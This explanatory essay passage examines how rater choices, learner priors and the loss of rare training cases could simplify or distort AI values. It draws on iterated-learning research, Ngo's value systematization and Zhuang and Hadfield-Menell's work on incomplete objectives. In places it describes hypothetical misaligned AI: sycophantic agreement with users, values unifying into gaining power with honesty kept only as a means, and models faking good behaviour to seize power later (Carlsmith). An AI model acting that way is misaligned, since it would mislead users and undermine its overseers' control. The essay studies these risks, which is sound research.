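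For moral questions, the results depend heavily on the raters. When a user's moral or interpersonal claim was contested, raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 19.6 points in Chatbot Arena, 14.7 in HH-RLHF and 3.3 in Community Alignment. When the claim was invalid, raters in Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, but those in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable one. Developers could therefore push a model in different directions by choosing different raters, even if every rater were sincere.

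Automatic judges can add a similar pressure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values that might lead an AI judge to favour flattery, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, with scoring instructions that either emphasised or suppressed these values. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained with the values emphasised produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. The team had chosen these values because they were likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

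Evidence that raters reward inoffensiveness is much weaker. A judge who values social harmony might favour soft answers, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured agreement, which can conflict with inoffensiveness, as when a model agrees with a user's offensive opinion. ChatGPT's many neutral answers to political questions are consistent with selection for inoffensiveness, but developers' instructions or the training text could also explain them.

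Some ratings may reflect no preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that one person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Independent errors of this kind mostly weaken selection, because they favour no particular answer. Shared biases are more serious. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* warns that raters who work under the same conditions may make the same errors, so comparing their ratings would not reveal them.

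Selection for agreement fits neither of the outcomes in the lying example. A model that always agreed would condemn lying to one user and defend it to another, so its answers across all users could remain as varied as the users themselves. Its behaviour would still follow a short rule, which is to agree with the user, so someone who knew only a user's opinion could predict the model's reply on almost any subject.

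## How the learner's own biases shape what survives repeated training

Raters and filters influence a line of models from outside, but each model also has its own biases. If a model finds one rule easier to learn than another, it may infer the easier rule even from examples of the harder one, and then generate examples of the easier rule for the next model. Cognitive scientists use the term iterated learning for this kind of process, in which each learner infers a rule from examples the previous learner produced. They have used it mainly to explain why human languages are so regular.

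### Chains that return to the prior

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends up if the learners follow Bayes' rule. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives a probability for each candidate rule, and revises these probabilities when it sees data.

Suppose there are two candidate rules about lying. The simple rule is that lying is always wrong, and the complex rule is that lying is wrong unless it saves a life. Every learner starts by giving the simple rule a probability of 0.85. It then sees one verdict on a lie that would save a life. This verdict fits the previous learner's rule 80% of the time and is a mistake the other 20%. If the verdict condemns the lie, the probability of the simple rule rises to

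(0.8 × 0.85) / (0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15) = 0.96.

If the verdict approves of the lie, the probability falls only to 0.59.

Some learners sample from their beliefs, so they adopt a rule with the probability they give it. Suppose that, across many chains of such learners, 85% of one generation hold the simple rule. Then 71% of their verdicts condemn the lie. In the next generation, 96% of the learners who see one of these verdicts adopt the simple rule, as do 59% of those who see one of the other 29%. These adopters make up 68% and 17% of the new generation, so the simple rule's share stays at 85%. From any other starting point, the share moves towards 85%. If every chain starts with the complex rule, the simple rule's share is 66% after one generation, 81% after two and 84% after three.

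Griffiths and Kalish prove that this happens with any prior and any amount of data, as long as a chain can get from any rule to any other. The prior influences the chain in every generation, but the original data influence it only once. Under random copying, by contrast, the original shares permanently determine the odds of each outcome. A chain of sampling learners keeps switching between rules indefinitely and holds the simple rule 85% of the time.

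Other learners always adopt the rule they consider most probable. In the example, they choose the simple rule whatever they see, because it still has a probability of 0.59 after a verdict against it. The simple rule therefore reaches 100% in one generation and stays there. But the outcome for these best-guess learners depends on the quality and amount of data, as the table shows.

| Data per generation | Simple rule's final share, sampling learners | Simple rule's final share, best-guess learners |
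|---|---|---|
| One verdict, 80% reliable | 85% | 100% |
| One verdict, 90% reliable | 85% | 50% |
| Ten verdicts, each 80% reliable | 85% | 84% |

Best-guess learners follow a single verdict that is 90% reliable because it outweighs the prior. Mistakes are equally common in both directions, so the two rules end up with equal shares.

More data slows sampling learners down but doesn't change where they end up. With one verdict per generation, they close more than half of the gap to 85% in one generation. With ten verdicts, closing half of the gap takes ten generations, and with twenty it takes about 120. A developer who trains each model on thousands of clear verdicts about a question would therefore see almost no movement towards the prior.

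The two rules differ only on lies that save a life, which are rare. Griffiths and Kalish point out that when two hypotheses predict the same data, seeing that data does not shift the learner from its prior. If a training set contains no life-saving lies, a sampling learner therefore adopts the simple rule 85% of the time, and a best-guess learner always does, even if every earlier model accepted the exception. The learner's bias thus has the most influence when rare cases are lost, because the learner fills the gap with whatever it finds easiest to infer.

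The rule that is easiest to learn need not be simple. Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" to cover everything that affects how readily a learner adopts a hypothesis, including memory limits and knowledge from other subjects. A language model's prior would therefore include what it learned from human text in earlier training. If so, a model that returns to its prior could be returning to common human opinion, which would be regression to the centre.

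Some evidence suggests that people behave as the theorem predicts. Kalish (2007) reports an experiment in which people in chains each learned how one quantity depends on another from the previous person's answers. The chains converged on the relationships people already tended to expect.

### One answer or one rule

A bias towards simplicity can produce two very different results. *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues, 2015) used simulations and laboratory experiments to show that the structure of language comes from two competing pressures. Learning favours languages with a short description, and communication favours languages that can express many meanings.

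Suppose a language has to describe 27 pictures that combine three shapes, three colours and three quantities. With 27 unrelated words, speakers could distinguish every picture, but the language would be hard to learn. A language with a single word for all 27 pictures would be very easy to learn but could not distinguish them. Researchers call such a language degenerate, and compression alone tends to produce one. A language with one syllable for each shape, colour and quantity needs only nine syllables and still distinguishes all 27 pictures.

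In *Searching for Structure*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024) gave text descriptions of 27 such items to pairs of agents running on Meta's language model Llama 3 70B. The agents started with random vocabularies, given in their prompts, and used them to tell each other which item to pick. The vocabularies became more structured as the agents communicated. Passing them on to new agents made them easier to learn, but sometimes also degenerate.

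This distinction applies to values only by analogy. A model that answers "it depends" to every moral question resembles the language with one word, while one that always saves the most lives resembles the structured language, because its one short rule gives different answers in different situations. If the analogy holds, repeated training with no check on the answers would make values bland. Training that also required each answer to suit its situation would favour a small set of general rules.

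The analogy is imperfect because nobody has to work out a situation from a moral verdict the way a listener has to work out which picture a speaker means. Many situations can share the verdict "yes" without causing confusion, so the pressure against giving one answer to everything may be much weaker for values than for words.

### Language models as iterated learners

*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applied the theory to language models. Ren and colleagues assume that every model in the chain has the same prior and picks its best guess. They argue that the chain must then end with a single hypothesis, the one with the highest prior probability, at least among those close to it. A task between learning and teaching can change the outcome by ruling out some hypotheses. For instance, a filter that rejects evasive answers could keep the chain from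 ending with "it depends".

Under these assumptions, if a model's prior even slightly favours one good way of answering over another, the less favoured way eventually disappears. Ren and colleagues compare this to the loss of rare behaviour in model collapse. However, the lying example suggests that the result needs further conditions, because best-guess learners keep switching between the two rules indefinitely when verdicts are 90% reliable.

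Ren and colleagues tested the theory on GPT-4 and several other models. Each model inferred from a few examples which objects turn on a light, then wrote examples for the next. They report that the results support their predictions, but these models learned from examples in their prompts and were not retrained. The theory also assumes that the models share a prior, which fits a chain of identical models better than successive commercial releases, where developers change both the architecture and the data.

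A bias can grow without any loss of rare outputs. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang (2025) found that GPT-2 moved steadily to the political right over rounds of retraining, even when countermeasures limited model collapse.

The most direct test of the cultural theory on retrained models is a May 2026 preprint, *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on the models' own output for ten generations, beginning with 50,000 passages of ordinary text. In each generation, the current model wrote 50,000 continuations at a temperature of 0.8, and the team fine-tuned the next model on them. They started each fine-tuning run from the same base model so that every learner had the same prior.

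The main measure was systematicity, which is high when sentences with similar meanings also have similar grammatical forms. For example, "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student" describe the same kind of event with the same structure. In Llama-2, systematicity rose from 0.41 in the original text to 0.47 in the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Accuracy on a separate test of generalisation to new sentences rose from 0.34 to 0.39 and then fell to 0.21 over the same generations. Mistral's systematicity also peaked in the third generation.

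Guo and colleagues attribute the rise in systematicity to compression, which at first organises the language, and the fall to the lack of any need for the language to communicate. The rise might instead have come from removing errors in the original text, so they repeated the experiment with artificial text that was already perfectly regular. Systematicity still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, which is weak support for their interpretation. The later fall, to 0.33, is much clearer.

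They also filtered the output. Keeping a random 70% of the passages made no difference. When they kept the 70% that a larger model scored highest for answering questions, avoiding contradictions and holding up when summarised, systematicity was still 0.48 in the tenth generation. This fits the claim that structure needs a communicative purpose as well as a learner who prefers simplicity.

A second measure, the share of English verb forms that followed the regular pattern, is closer to the loss of moral exceptions. This share rose in every reported generation, from 62% to 87%. Rare irregular forms were lost first, so "wrung" became "wringed" by the third generation, while common forms such as "went" mostly survived. With the quality filter, the share reached only 71%, so filtering for usefulness preserved more exceptions as well as more structure.

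The study measured grammar and wording, not values, and it comes from a single group. Its models may also have changed partly because a temperature of 0.8 sharpens the output in every generation, which has nothing to do with a learner's prior. Sharpening is unlikely to explain everything, because systematicity also rose and fell at a temperature of 1. It peaked in the fourth generation at that temperature and in the second at 0.5.

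### Chains and conversations without retraining

Text can also drift when language models rewrite it repeatedly without being retrained. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had a model rephrase a text, take inspiration from it or continue it, then gave the result to a fresh copy of the same model with the same instruction. They repeated this for 50 steps, with six models and 20 starting texts. They looked for attractors, properties that texts approach from many different starting points.

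To locate an attractor, they fitted a straight line to the scores of the texts:

final score = I + s × starting score.

The attractor's position is I / (1 − s), the starting score that would not change, and its strength is 1 − s. If I is 0.4 and s is 0.2, the attractor is at 0.5 with a strength of 0.8, and texts that start one point apart end 0.2 points apart.

Toxicity, measured by a classifier, quickly fell to nearly zero, the low end of the scale, but most people would call a text without any insults bland. On positivity, the texts from the two Llama 3 models lost variety but ended up in two clusters rather than at a single point. The fitted line gives only one position, which may lie between the clusters, where there are few texts. Attraction was strongest when the instructions left the model the most freedom, such as when it had to continue a text.

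Perez and colleagues avoid calling attractors priors because they doubt that language models have priors in the way people do. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) assume that models do have them, and use chains to measure GPT-4's in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. In one experiment, they gave GPT-4 the results of ten coin flips, and it estimated how often the coin would land heads. They then simulated ten new flips at that rate and gave GPT-4 the results, continuing for twelve rounds. Across 100 chains, the estimates moved away from the middle and gathered near 0% and 100%. If this reflects GPT-4's prior for an unfamiliar coin, that prior favours a heavy bias toward either heads or tails. The experiment tested only coin flips, but a return to the prior can evidently lead to the ends of a scale as well as its centre.

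Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) used a simulation to ask whether something similar happens to values. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, they gave about 1,200 simulated people the characteristics of real respondents to the World Values Survey. The survey's answers place people on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from "survival", which emphasises economic and physical security, to "self-expression". Each simulated person had about six conversations, on topics such as retirement age and water limits for farmers, and kept a summary of each in memory.

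At the start, 19.8% of the characters had been assigned moderate positions on both scales. By the end, an AI judge put only 13.0% in this group when GPT-4o played the characters, 7.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.6% with Gemma-4-E4B. Many of the others had moved to traditional and survival values. The share with that combination grew from 10.3% to between 18.4% and 39.2%, depending on the model. Some combinations that were rare in the survey, such as secular values with survival values, also became more common. The models didn't average people's values or just amplify the largest group.

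Most of this change was already present in the first two conversations. Under the stricter of two criteria, fewer than half of the characters expressed their assigned values even then, and only 1.9% to 6.4% changed noticeably afterwards. The result is therefore better evidence that models misrepresent moderate people than that an attractor pulls characters away from moderate values over time. The topics may also have contributed, since people of any outlook are likely to mention economic security when discussing unemployment benefits. When Atif and colleagues removed the demographic details and simulated a smaller group, GPT-4o kept the moderate share steady, while the other two models still reduced it.

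### Whether a preference for simplicity extends to values

Neural networks often favour simple patterns, and Guo and colleagues attribute the spread of regular verbs to this bias. None of these experiments tested whether the bias also affects moral judgements, and there are reasons to doubt that it would produce a sweeping moral principle.

The simplest pattern a network can learn is to give the same output for every input. To follow the rule of saving the most lives, a model has to work out how many people each option would affect, which is much harder than always answering "it depends". A preference for simplicity would therefore favour blandness unless something else in training required different answers to different questions.

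How simple a rule is for a network also depends on the network's earlier training. Human text includes many discussions in which people excuse a lie that saves a life. A model trained on that text may learn a rule against lying that includes this exception as easily as one that doesn't, even though the exception makes the rule longer to state. In that case, the 0.85 in the lying example would be far too high.

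A general rule can spread only among cases the network treats as similar. "Wrung" can become "wringed" because the network handles "wring" like regular verbs. For a moral principle to spread this way, the network would have to treat a lie, a hospital budget and a speed limit as instances of the same problem, perhaps by representing all three in terms of expected deaths. If it handled them separately, each topic might become simpler on its own, leaving a shorter list of unrelated verdicts rather than a single value.

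Zhu and Griffiths found indirect evidence against a universal preference for simplicity. They asked GPT-4 to judge how strongly a protein and other background causes affected a gene's activity, then compared three priors that might explain its judgements: one they had measured, one with no preference, and one psychologists had proposed for people, which favours simple explanations with few, strong causes. The simplicity prior fitted worst in all four comparisons. For causes that increased the gene's activity, its correlation with GPT-4's judgements was 0.79, compared with 0.85 for the prior with no preference. The study covered only one older model and one kind of problem, and causal judgements may be a poor guide to moral ones.

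Data would easily outweigh even a strong preference for simplicity. If each verdict is 80% reliable, it shifts the odds between a simple rule and one with an exception by a factor of four, so ten more verdicts for the exception than against it can overcome a prior of a million to one. Most people think it wrong to kill a healthy person for organs that would save five others, and a model that learned from a few dozen clear statements of this view would be unlikely to adopt a rule that ignores it. The bias would matter mainly for exceptions that had almost vanished from the training data.

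## Whether losing exceptions leads to one simple overarching value

A learner that prefers regular patterns may turn "wrung" into "wringed", but an overarching value such as saving the most lives has to cover situations that look nothing alike. Ngo's theory of value systematization explains how an agent might come to hold such a value. The theory describes changes within one agent, not the loss of rare data over generations, so connecting the two takes several further steps.

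### Ngo's theory

*Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) starts by comparing values to scientific theories. Physicists once treated Newton's laws as fundamental and now treat them as a special case of general relativity. Ngo thinks agents can likewise come to treat values they once held as fundamental as special cases of a more general value. Data limit how far scientists can simplify a theory, and an agent's tendency to keep its existing values and goals, which Ngo calls conservatism, limits how far it can simplify its values.

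His clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximising welfare, even when this leads to conclusions that most people reject. Other examples depart less from the original values. Someone who objects to many separate harms to nature may become an environmentalist, and a child who likes winning games may grow into an adult who wants large-scale achievements.

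Ngo expects advanced AI systems to begin with a mixture of values that earned rewards in training. People would approve of some, such as honesty and obedience, and of others only in some contexts, such as curiosity or gaining access to more tools. They would reward a few by mistake, such as appearing trustworthy without deserving it. At first these values would limit one another, because a plan to seize power would conflict with many of them. The danger comes if the system unifies its values, since curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources could all become special cases of gaining power over the world. Honesty might then survive only as a means, just as a person who values honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian and start lying whenever it is useful. Unification can also be harmless, for example if obedience and human morality combine into doing what people would have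 wanted under ideal conditions.

Ngo gives several reasons to expect this. Neural networks tend to favour simple solutions, and common training methods strengthen this tendency. In a phenomenon called grokking, a network that has long since fitted its training examples suddenly gets much better at new ones, apparently because it has found a simpler solution. Ngo summarises his theory as "grokking values". Developers might also reward models for describing their intentions accurately before acting, which would favour intentions that are quick to state and justify. Finally, separate rules sometimes conflict, and a broader value can settle the conflict.

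Ngo concedes that this is very speculative, and he doubts the most extreme version, in which an AI fills the universe with some tiny molecular pattern. The AI would have to abandon nearly everything its earlier versions valued to adopt such a goal. Even a superintelligence would think partly in high-level concepts, so "maximise power" could be about as simple for it as a goal about molecules.

### Objections and replies

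Some readers of the post doubted that an agent would ever replace its values in this way. They argued that an agent that cares about honesty, kindness and fairness could use a principle that generates all three as a shortcut, and keep checking the results against the original values, without starting to care about the principle itself. Ngo replied that the original values are often too vague to survive unchanged. Before Darwin, people had a rough idea that organisms suited their environments, and the theory of evolution changed that idea as well as explaining it. Similarly, a person who opposes lying may have no clear view of what counts as a lie until a broader principle settles the matter.

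Another commenter asked why conflicts between values need a principled solution, when people often follow the stronger feeling. An agent could also add a special case, such as "in this situation, kindness wins". Chess players improve partly by learning exceptions to the rules they were taught as beginners, so expertise can make rules more complicated. Ngo accepts that an agent can keep its separate rules, but thinks it must then leave many cases undefined, which most people seem to tolerate.

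Evidence from people is also hard to apply to AI. One commenter argued that human brains have no special process for systematizing and just constantly adjust concrete and abstract expectations to each other. Ngo answered that we would still need to explain why some people systematize far more than others of similar intelligence. Others pointed out that the habit of justifying every moral judgement by a general principle is most common among educated Westerners. Ngo notes that people rarely systematize their tastes in food. He expects early AIs to systematize less than people do, because human brains are more limited in size and data and so need to simplify more.

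Systematization may also be a mistake. One commenter considered utilitarianism a failed attempt at it that sacrificed far too much for simplicity. Ngo agrees that an agent should neither fully systematize its values nor fully preserve them, and says that finding the right balance would take a theory of cognition and morality that nobody has. Another commenter wrote that "the simplest values are no values", and in Ngo's theory conservatism has to stop systematization before no values are left.

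Ngo's later work, *Distributed vs centralized agents* (2026), contrasts centralized agents, which standard theories of rational choice describe, with distributed agents, which have no single controlling goal and whose parts keep more autonomy. Ngo says distributed agents are less efficient but more robust, though he admits that robustness is hard to define formally. If he is right, a capable agent might have good reason to keep several partly independent values.

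### From rare cases to one principle

The strongest argument that tail loss would produce an overarching value has five premises:

1. Exceptions to a principle appear mostly in rare cases.
2. Tail loss removes those cases from the training data.
3. A simpler principle then fits the remaining data.
4. A learner that favours simplicity adopts that principle.
5. The resulting agent applies it to new situations.

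Suppose a model's training text contains thousands of decisions in which saving more lives is right, and a few in which it is wrong because it would mean killing a patient for organs. If those few disappear, "save the most lives" fits every remaining decision. The model might then apply that rule to a hospital budget, a war or a patient whose organs could save five people.

Many exceptions are not rare. In the lying example, most answers allow lying to save a life, so tail loss would remove the absolute ban and keep the exception. Many other exceptions, such as white lies and killing in self-defence, are just as familiar. Some cases are also much more common in text than in life, such as diverting a runaway trolley, which philosophers and their students have written about for decades. The exceptions most at risk are those that people seldom write about, and developers who keep their original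 data would preserve many of these too.

Losing rare cases can also make a value narrower. Ngo calls this narrowing value concretization and gives the example of an AI with the goal of acquiring resources, which developers then fine-tune in environments where money is the only resource. The goal of acquiring money earns as much reward there as the broader goal, and may replace it if it is also simpler to represent. Tail loss creates similar conditions by reducing the range of situations in the data. A model that valued honesty in general might end up valuing only accurate answers to common questions.

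### When exceptions justify a richer rule

We can test the premises about simplicity by counting the bits needed to describe a set of verdicts. The description consists of a rule and a list of the cases it gets wrong, and a learner that favours simplicity chooses the description with the fewest bits.

Suppose there are 1,000 verdicts on lies. Of these, 980 condemn the lie and 20 approve of it because it saves a life. The rule "lying is wrong" needs a list of 20 exceptions. There are C(1000, 20) ways to choose 20 cases from 1,000, so the list costs

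log₂ C(1000, 20) ≈ 138 bits.

(This leaves out the few bits needed to state the number of exceptions.) The richer rule "lying is wrong unless it saves a life" needs no list of exceptions. If it takes 100 more bits to state than the simple rule, it still takes 38 fewer bits than the simple rule and its list together.

If tail loss leaves only five exceptions among 1,000 verdicts, listing them takes about 43 bits. The simple rule plus this list is then 57 bits shorter than the richer rule, so the learner chooses the simple rule. It keeps choosing the simple rule up to 13 exceptions, which take 97 bits to list, and switches to the richer rule at 14, which take 103.

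When only five exceptions are left, the learner still gets all five right because they are on its list. But it no longer has a reason for them, so it would condemn a life-saving lie that was not on the list. A model could therefore lose the ability to recognise new exceptions while still handling familiar ones correctly, and a test that reused familiar examples would not detect this.

The result depends on the number of exceptions as well as their share:

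| Verdicts | Exceptions | Cost of listing them | Shorter description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 138 bits | Richer rule |
| 1,000 | 5 (0.5%) | 43 bits | Simple rule with a list |
| 100,000 | 500 (0.5%) | 4,536 bits | Richer rule |
| 100,000 | 5 (0.005%) | 76 bits | Simple rule with a list |

Among 100,000 verdicts, seven exceptions are enough to justify the richer rule. So for a model with a very large training set, a fall in exceptions from 2% to 0.5% would make no difference. They would have to disappear almost completely before the simpler rule became the better choice.

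The figure of 100 bits is only an assumption, and the true number may be lower. *Scheming AIs*, a report by the philosopher Carlsmith, examines a similar question, whether training favours models that fake good behaviour to gain power later. Some people expect it to because such models can have very simple goals. Carlsmith replies that a capable model needs concepts such as honesty to understand the world, whatever its goals are. Using one of these concepts as a goal may then require very little extra information. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, the simplest possible goal would save at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion.

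The same reasoning applies to exceptions, since a language model already has the concept of saving a life. If adding that concept to the rule took 50 bits instead of 100, six exceptions among 1,000 would be enough to justify it. Carlsmith also notes that a very strong preference for simplicity could lead to a goal unrelated to anything in training, such as maximising hydrogen. He finds this implausible, which is a reason to doubt that the preference is that strong.

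Some real networks drop exceptions that are still in the data, although they don't calculate the shortest description. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) studied small networks that learned arithmetic from examples with some deliberately wrong answers. Separate neurons memorised the wrong answers, and once these were removed, the network followed the rule perfectly. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, and dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, are common ways to prevent overfitting. Both had much the same effect, reducing the number of memorising neurons. This supports the premise that a learner favours the simpler rule, but only for exceptions with no pattern. A network could learn the reason for an exception such as lying to save a life.

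*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a theoretical model of this trade-off, in which a network has to learn a rule and memorise facts that don't follow it. A single parameter sets the proportion of such facts. Losing rare behaviour over model generations would correspond to lowering that parameter, although moral exceptions are less arbitrary than these facts.

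The order of training also matters. A later generation may start from a model that learned exceptions from human text, then train on data that lacks them. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) tested a similar sequence. Networks that learned exceptions first and rules afterwards did markedly worse on the exceptions (estimated effect −0.129) and slightly better on ordinary cases (+0.020). But they no longer did worse on the exceptions when the experiment included a washout, which controls for temporary effects of the most recent training. The networks may have been temporarily biased towards the rule without having lost the exceptions.

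### What a model does in missing cases

Suppose all 20 exceptions disappear and only the 980 condemnations remain. Each missing case could get either verdict, so about a million (2²⁰) sets of verdicts fit the remaining data equally well. "Lying is always wrong" gives only one of these sets. Which one the learner adopts depends on its own biases, as in chains of learners that return to their prior.

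The model might not extend the rule confidently to unfamiliar cases. Asked whether to lie to a murderer about where a friend is hiding, it might condemn the lie, or it might give a different answer each time because it has learned nothing reliable about such cases. It might also refuse to answer, say "it depends", or revert to common human opinion and approve of the lie. A rule such as "lying is wrong in everyday situations, and for anything unfamiliar, ask the user" also fits the 980 verdicts. That rule is longer, but it may be easy to learn because developers often train models to be cautious in unfamiliar situations.

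In December 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, set out a "behavioral selection model" of how AIs acquire motivations. In this model, training favours motivations that lead to rewarded behaviour, and the learner's priors also influence which ones it acquires. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, emphasises that AIs that behave identically in training can produce radically different outcomes after deployment if their motivations differ. An argument that losing rare behaviour leads to one overarching value therefore needs a separate reason to expect an AI to extend its remaining behaviour confidently to the lost cases, instead of showing ignorance, giving a default answer or refusing.

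### Erasing an exception or explaining it

A model's values can become simpler if it loses an exception or if it adopts a broader value that explains the exception. For example, a model that loses the exception for life-saving lies condemns every lie. It may instead come to value preventing harm, which explains both the usual ban on lying and the cases where lying is acceptable. This second process is what Ngo calls systematization, in which the agent's earlier values become special cases of the new one.

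Tail loss could make this second process less likely. If a model's data contains only harmful lies, "don't lie" and "prevent harm" both condemn every lie in it, so the data gives no basis for choosing between them. The two rules conflict over the rare lie that saves a life, and Ngo expects this kind of conflict to push agents towards broader values. Without that exception, the narrow rule works well enough. The same thing happens on a smaller scale with the 1,000 verdicts, where the learner drops the rule that explains the exceptions when too few of them remain.

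Losing exceptions is more likely to lead to one simple overarching value when the principle is already broad and the exceptions limit it. For example, the ban on killing people for their organs limits the principle "save the most lives". Losing that ban could leave the model with a sweeping principle, provided it already treated decisions about hospitals, roads and wars as the same kind of problem.

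A model can also have an overarching value without forgetting exceptions. A chess expert knows many exceptions to the beginner's rules about which pieces are worth most, and uses them all for the single aim of winning. Counting the exceptions that survive would therefore be a poor way to test whether a model has an overarching value.

Neither process increases goal intensity. A model that has erased the exception condemns more lies than before, but it may still drop its view at the first objection. One that has explained the exception may choose the less harmful of two answers without doing anything more to prevent harm. Intensity would increase if a model stopped caring about human life altogether, because it would then accept more deaths for the sake of honesty. But a model would hardly lose that concern because a few cases about lying had disappeared, since it also appears in medical advice,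 safety manuals and ordinary conversation.

### Whether agentic training could supply the intensity

Someone who thinks losing exceptions leads to one overarching value can reply that tail loss might produce a simple principle while agentic training produces the drive to pursue it. Developers also train models as agents and reward them for completing long tasks, which favours persistence.

This is a reasonable reply, since both could happen to the same model, but it also assumes that persistence learned on assigned tasks transfers to the model's moral principles. A coding agent might retry a failing program thirty times and still do nothing about its opinion that lying is wrong. Redwood Research warns that having motivations doesn't imply having a coherent long-term goal. It uses "motivation" broadly enough to include wanting every opening bracket in a program to have a closing one.

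An agent might make the connection itself by reasoning about what its values have in common. Ngo thinks this is possible, and that later training could then build the agent's conclusions into its weights. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the selection model leaves out such reflection, so the model can't be used to rule it out.

Developers could also train a model to hold a principle and pursue it persistently at the same time. Suppose they reward an agent for every false statement it corrects in a company's documents and never penalise it for the disruption it causes. It might learn to pursue accuracy even when this severely disrupts its colleagues' work. But that reward could produce the same result in a model that had never trained on another model's output. The loss of rare behaviour would contribute only by removing examples of when to leave a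 harmless error alone.

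## How moderate values can still produce extreme outcomes

An AI can do great damage without an overarching value or a strong drive if it plans well and its values leave out something important. Suppose a town asks an AI to divide its budget between roads, schools and flood defences. Texts about good local government often discuss roads and schools but seldom mention flood defences, because floods are rare. If those few mentions disappear over several generations of training, the AI may plan as though flood defences had no value.

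### A forgotten item in the budget

Suppose the town's welfare is the sum of the natural logarithms of the three amounts, in millions:

W = ln(roads) + ln(schools) + ln(flood defences).

Each extra million spent on the same item adds less than the one before. The best plan gives each of the three items 3.33 million, but an AI that has forgotten flood defences gives them nothing and spends 5 million on each of the other two. Its values are moderate, since it wants a balance between two ordinary goods and values each addition to either one less than the last. It cuts flood defences entirely because, by its own measure, doing so causes no loss.

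The table shows what happens as such an AI improves a budget that starts with too much spending on flood defences.

| Roads, schools, flood defences | Welfare as the AI measures it | Welfare with all three |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 6 | 1.39 | 3.18 |
| 3, 3, 4 | 2.20 | 3.58 |
| 3.33, 3.33, 3.33 | 2.41 | 3.61 |
| 4, 4, 2 | 2.77 | 3.47 |
| 4.5, 4.5, 1 | 3.01 | 3.01 |
| 4.95, 4.95, 0.1 | 3.20 | 0.90 |
| 5, 5, 0 | 3.22 | Falls without limit |

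The AI's first changes help the town. Its last changes do by far the most harm, although they add almost nothing by the AI's own measure. A weak optimizer might stop before making them.

A capable AI that had stopped valuing people's homes might still pay for flood defences to protect roads and schools, but it would have no reason to protect the homes. Forgetting is therefore most dangerous for things that are valuable in themselves but do little for the AI's remaining goals.

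### Why forgotten values fall to their minimum

The AI researcher Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system whose objective depends on only some variables will often set the others "to extreme values". Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out when this must happen in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021).

The paper describes the world as a list of attributes that people care about. People's utility rises with every attribute, but raising an attribute takes resources, and the total is fixed. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The AI's objective covers only some of the attributes, and the AI keeps changing the world until that objective is as high as it can be.

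Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest value. Suppose the AI settled on a budget that still included some money for flood defences, which its score omits. It could raise its score by moving a little of that money to roads, without spending more, so that budget could not have been the highest-scoring one. The argument applies even if the AI doesn't dislike flood defences, because they compete with roads for the same money.

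The second theorem guarantees that any incomplete objective leads to an arbitrarily bad result, but only if two conditions hold. Going far enough in any direction must always lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than any utility level we choose, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough.

Diminishing returns satisfy the condition if benefits and costs are sums of separate terms, the benefit per unit of cost shrinks towards zero, and the cost of an extra unit never gets close to zero. (The town's budget doesn't fit the theorem exactly, because logarithms are undefined for negative amounts, but welfare still falls without limit as flood spending approaches zero.) Diminishing returns make an agent's values look moderate, but here they also make forgetting harmful. If every million were worth the same wherever the town spent it, spending 5, 5 and 0 million would be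 as good as an even split.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, but include only the first two in the system's objective. As the system optimizes that objective, overall utility rises, levels off and then falls. Utility ends below its starting point whichever two of the four attributes the objective includes.

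### When forgetting does limited harm

The result is less alarming if the forgotten attribute cannot fall very far. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which true utility is happiness plus beauty, but the optimizer pursues only happiness and ends with 4.25 units of it and no beauty. This is a loss if the world started with 3 units of each, but a small gain if it started with 2 of each. The second theorem also does not apply to any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although optimizing an incomplete objective can clearly do harm when there is such a limit.

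Neth therefore proposes a simpler condition. If an omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every possible state in which it falls to that minimum is worse than today, then optimizing the incomplete objective will eventually make things worse than they are now. For tail loss, the question is whether gains elsewhere could ever make up for losing the forgotten consideration completely. How often people mention a consideration is a poor guide to the answer, since they may seldom mention it because it hardly matters or because they take it for granted, as they do breathable air in an office.

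An AI that remembers every consideration can still weigh them badly. In the town's budget, if flood defences keep only 2% of the weight of each of the other items, they receive about 0.1 million. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. The AI might still serve as many cheap meals as possible and leave every customer dissatisfied. This kind of outcome is possible whenever a state that people would hate cannot be improved in one respect without a loss in another.

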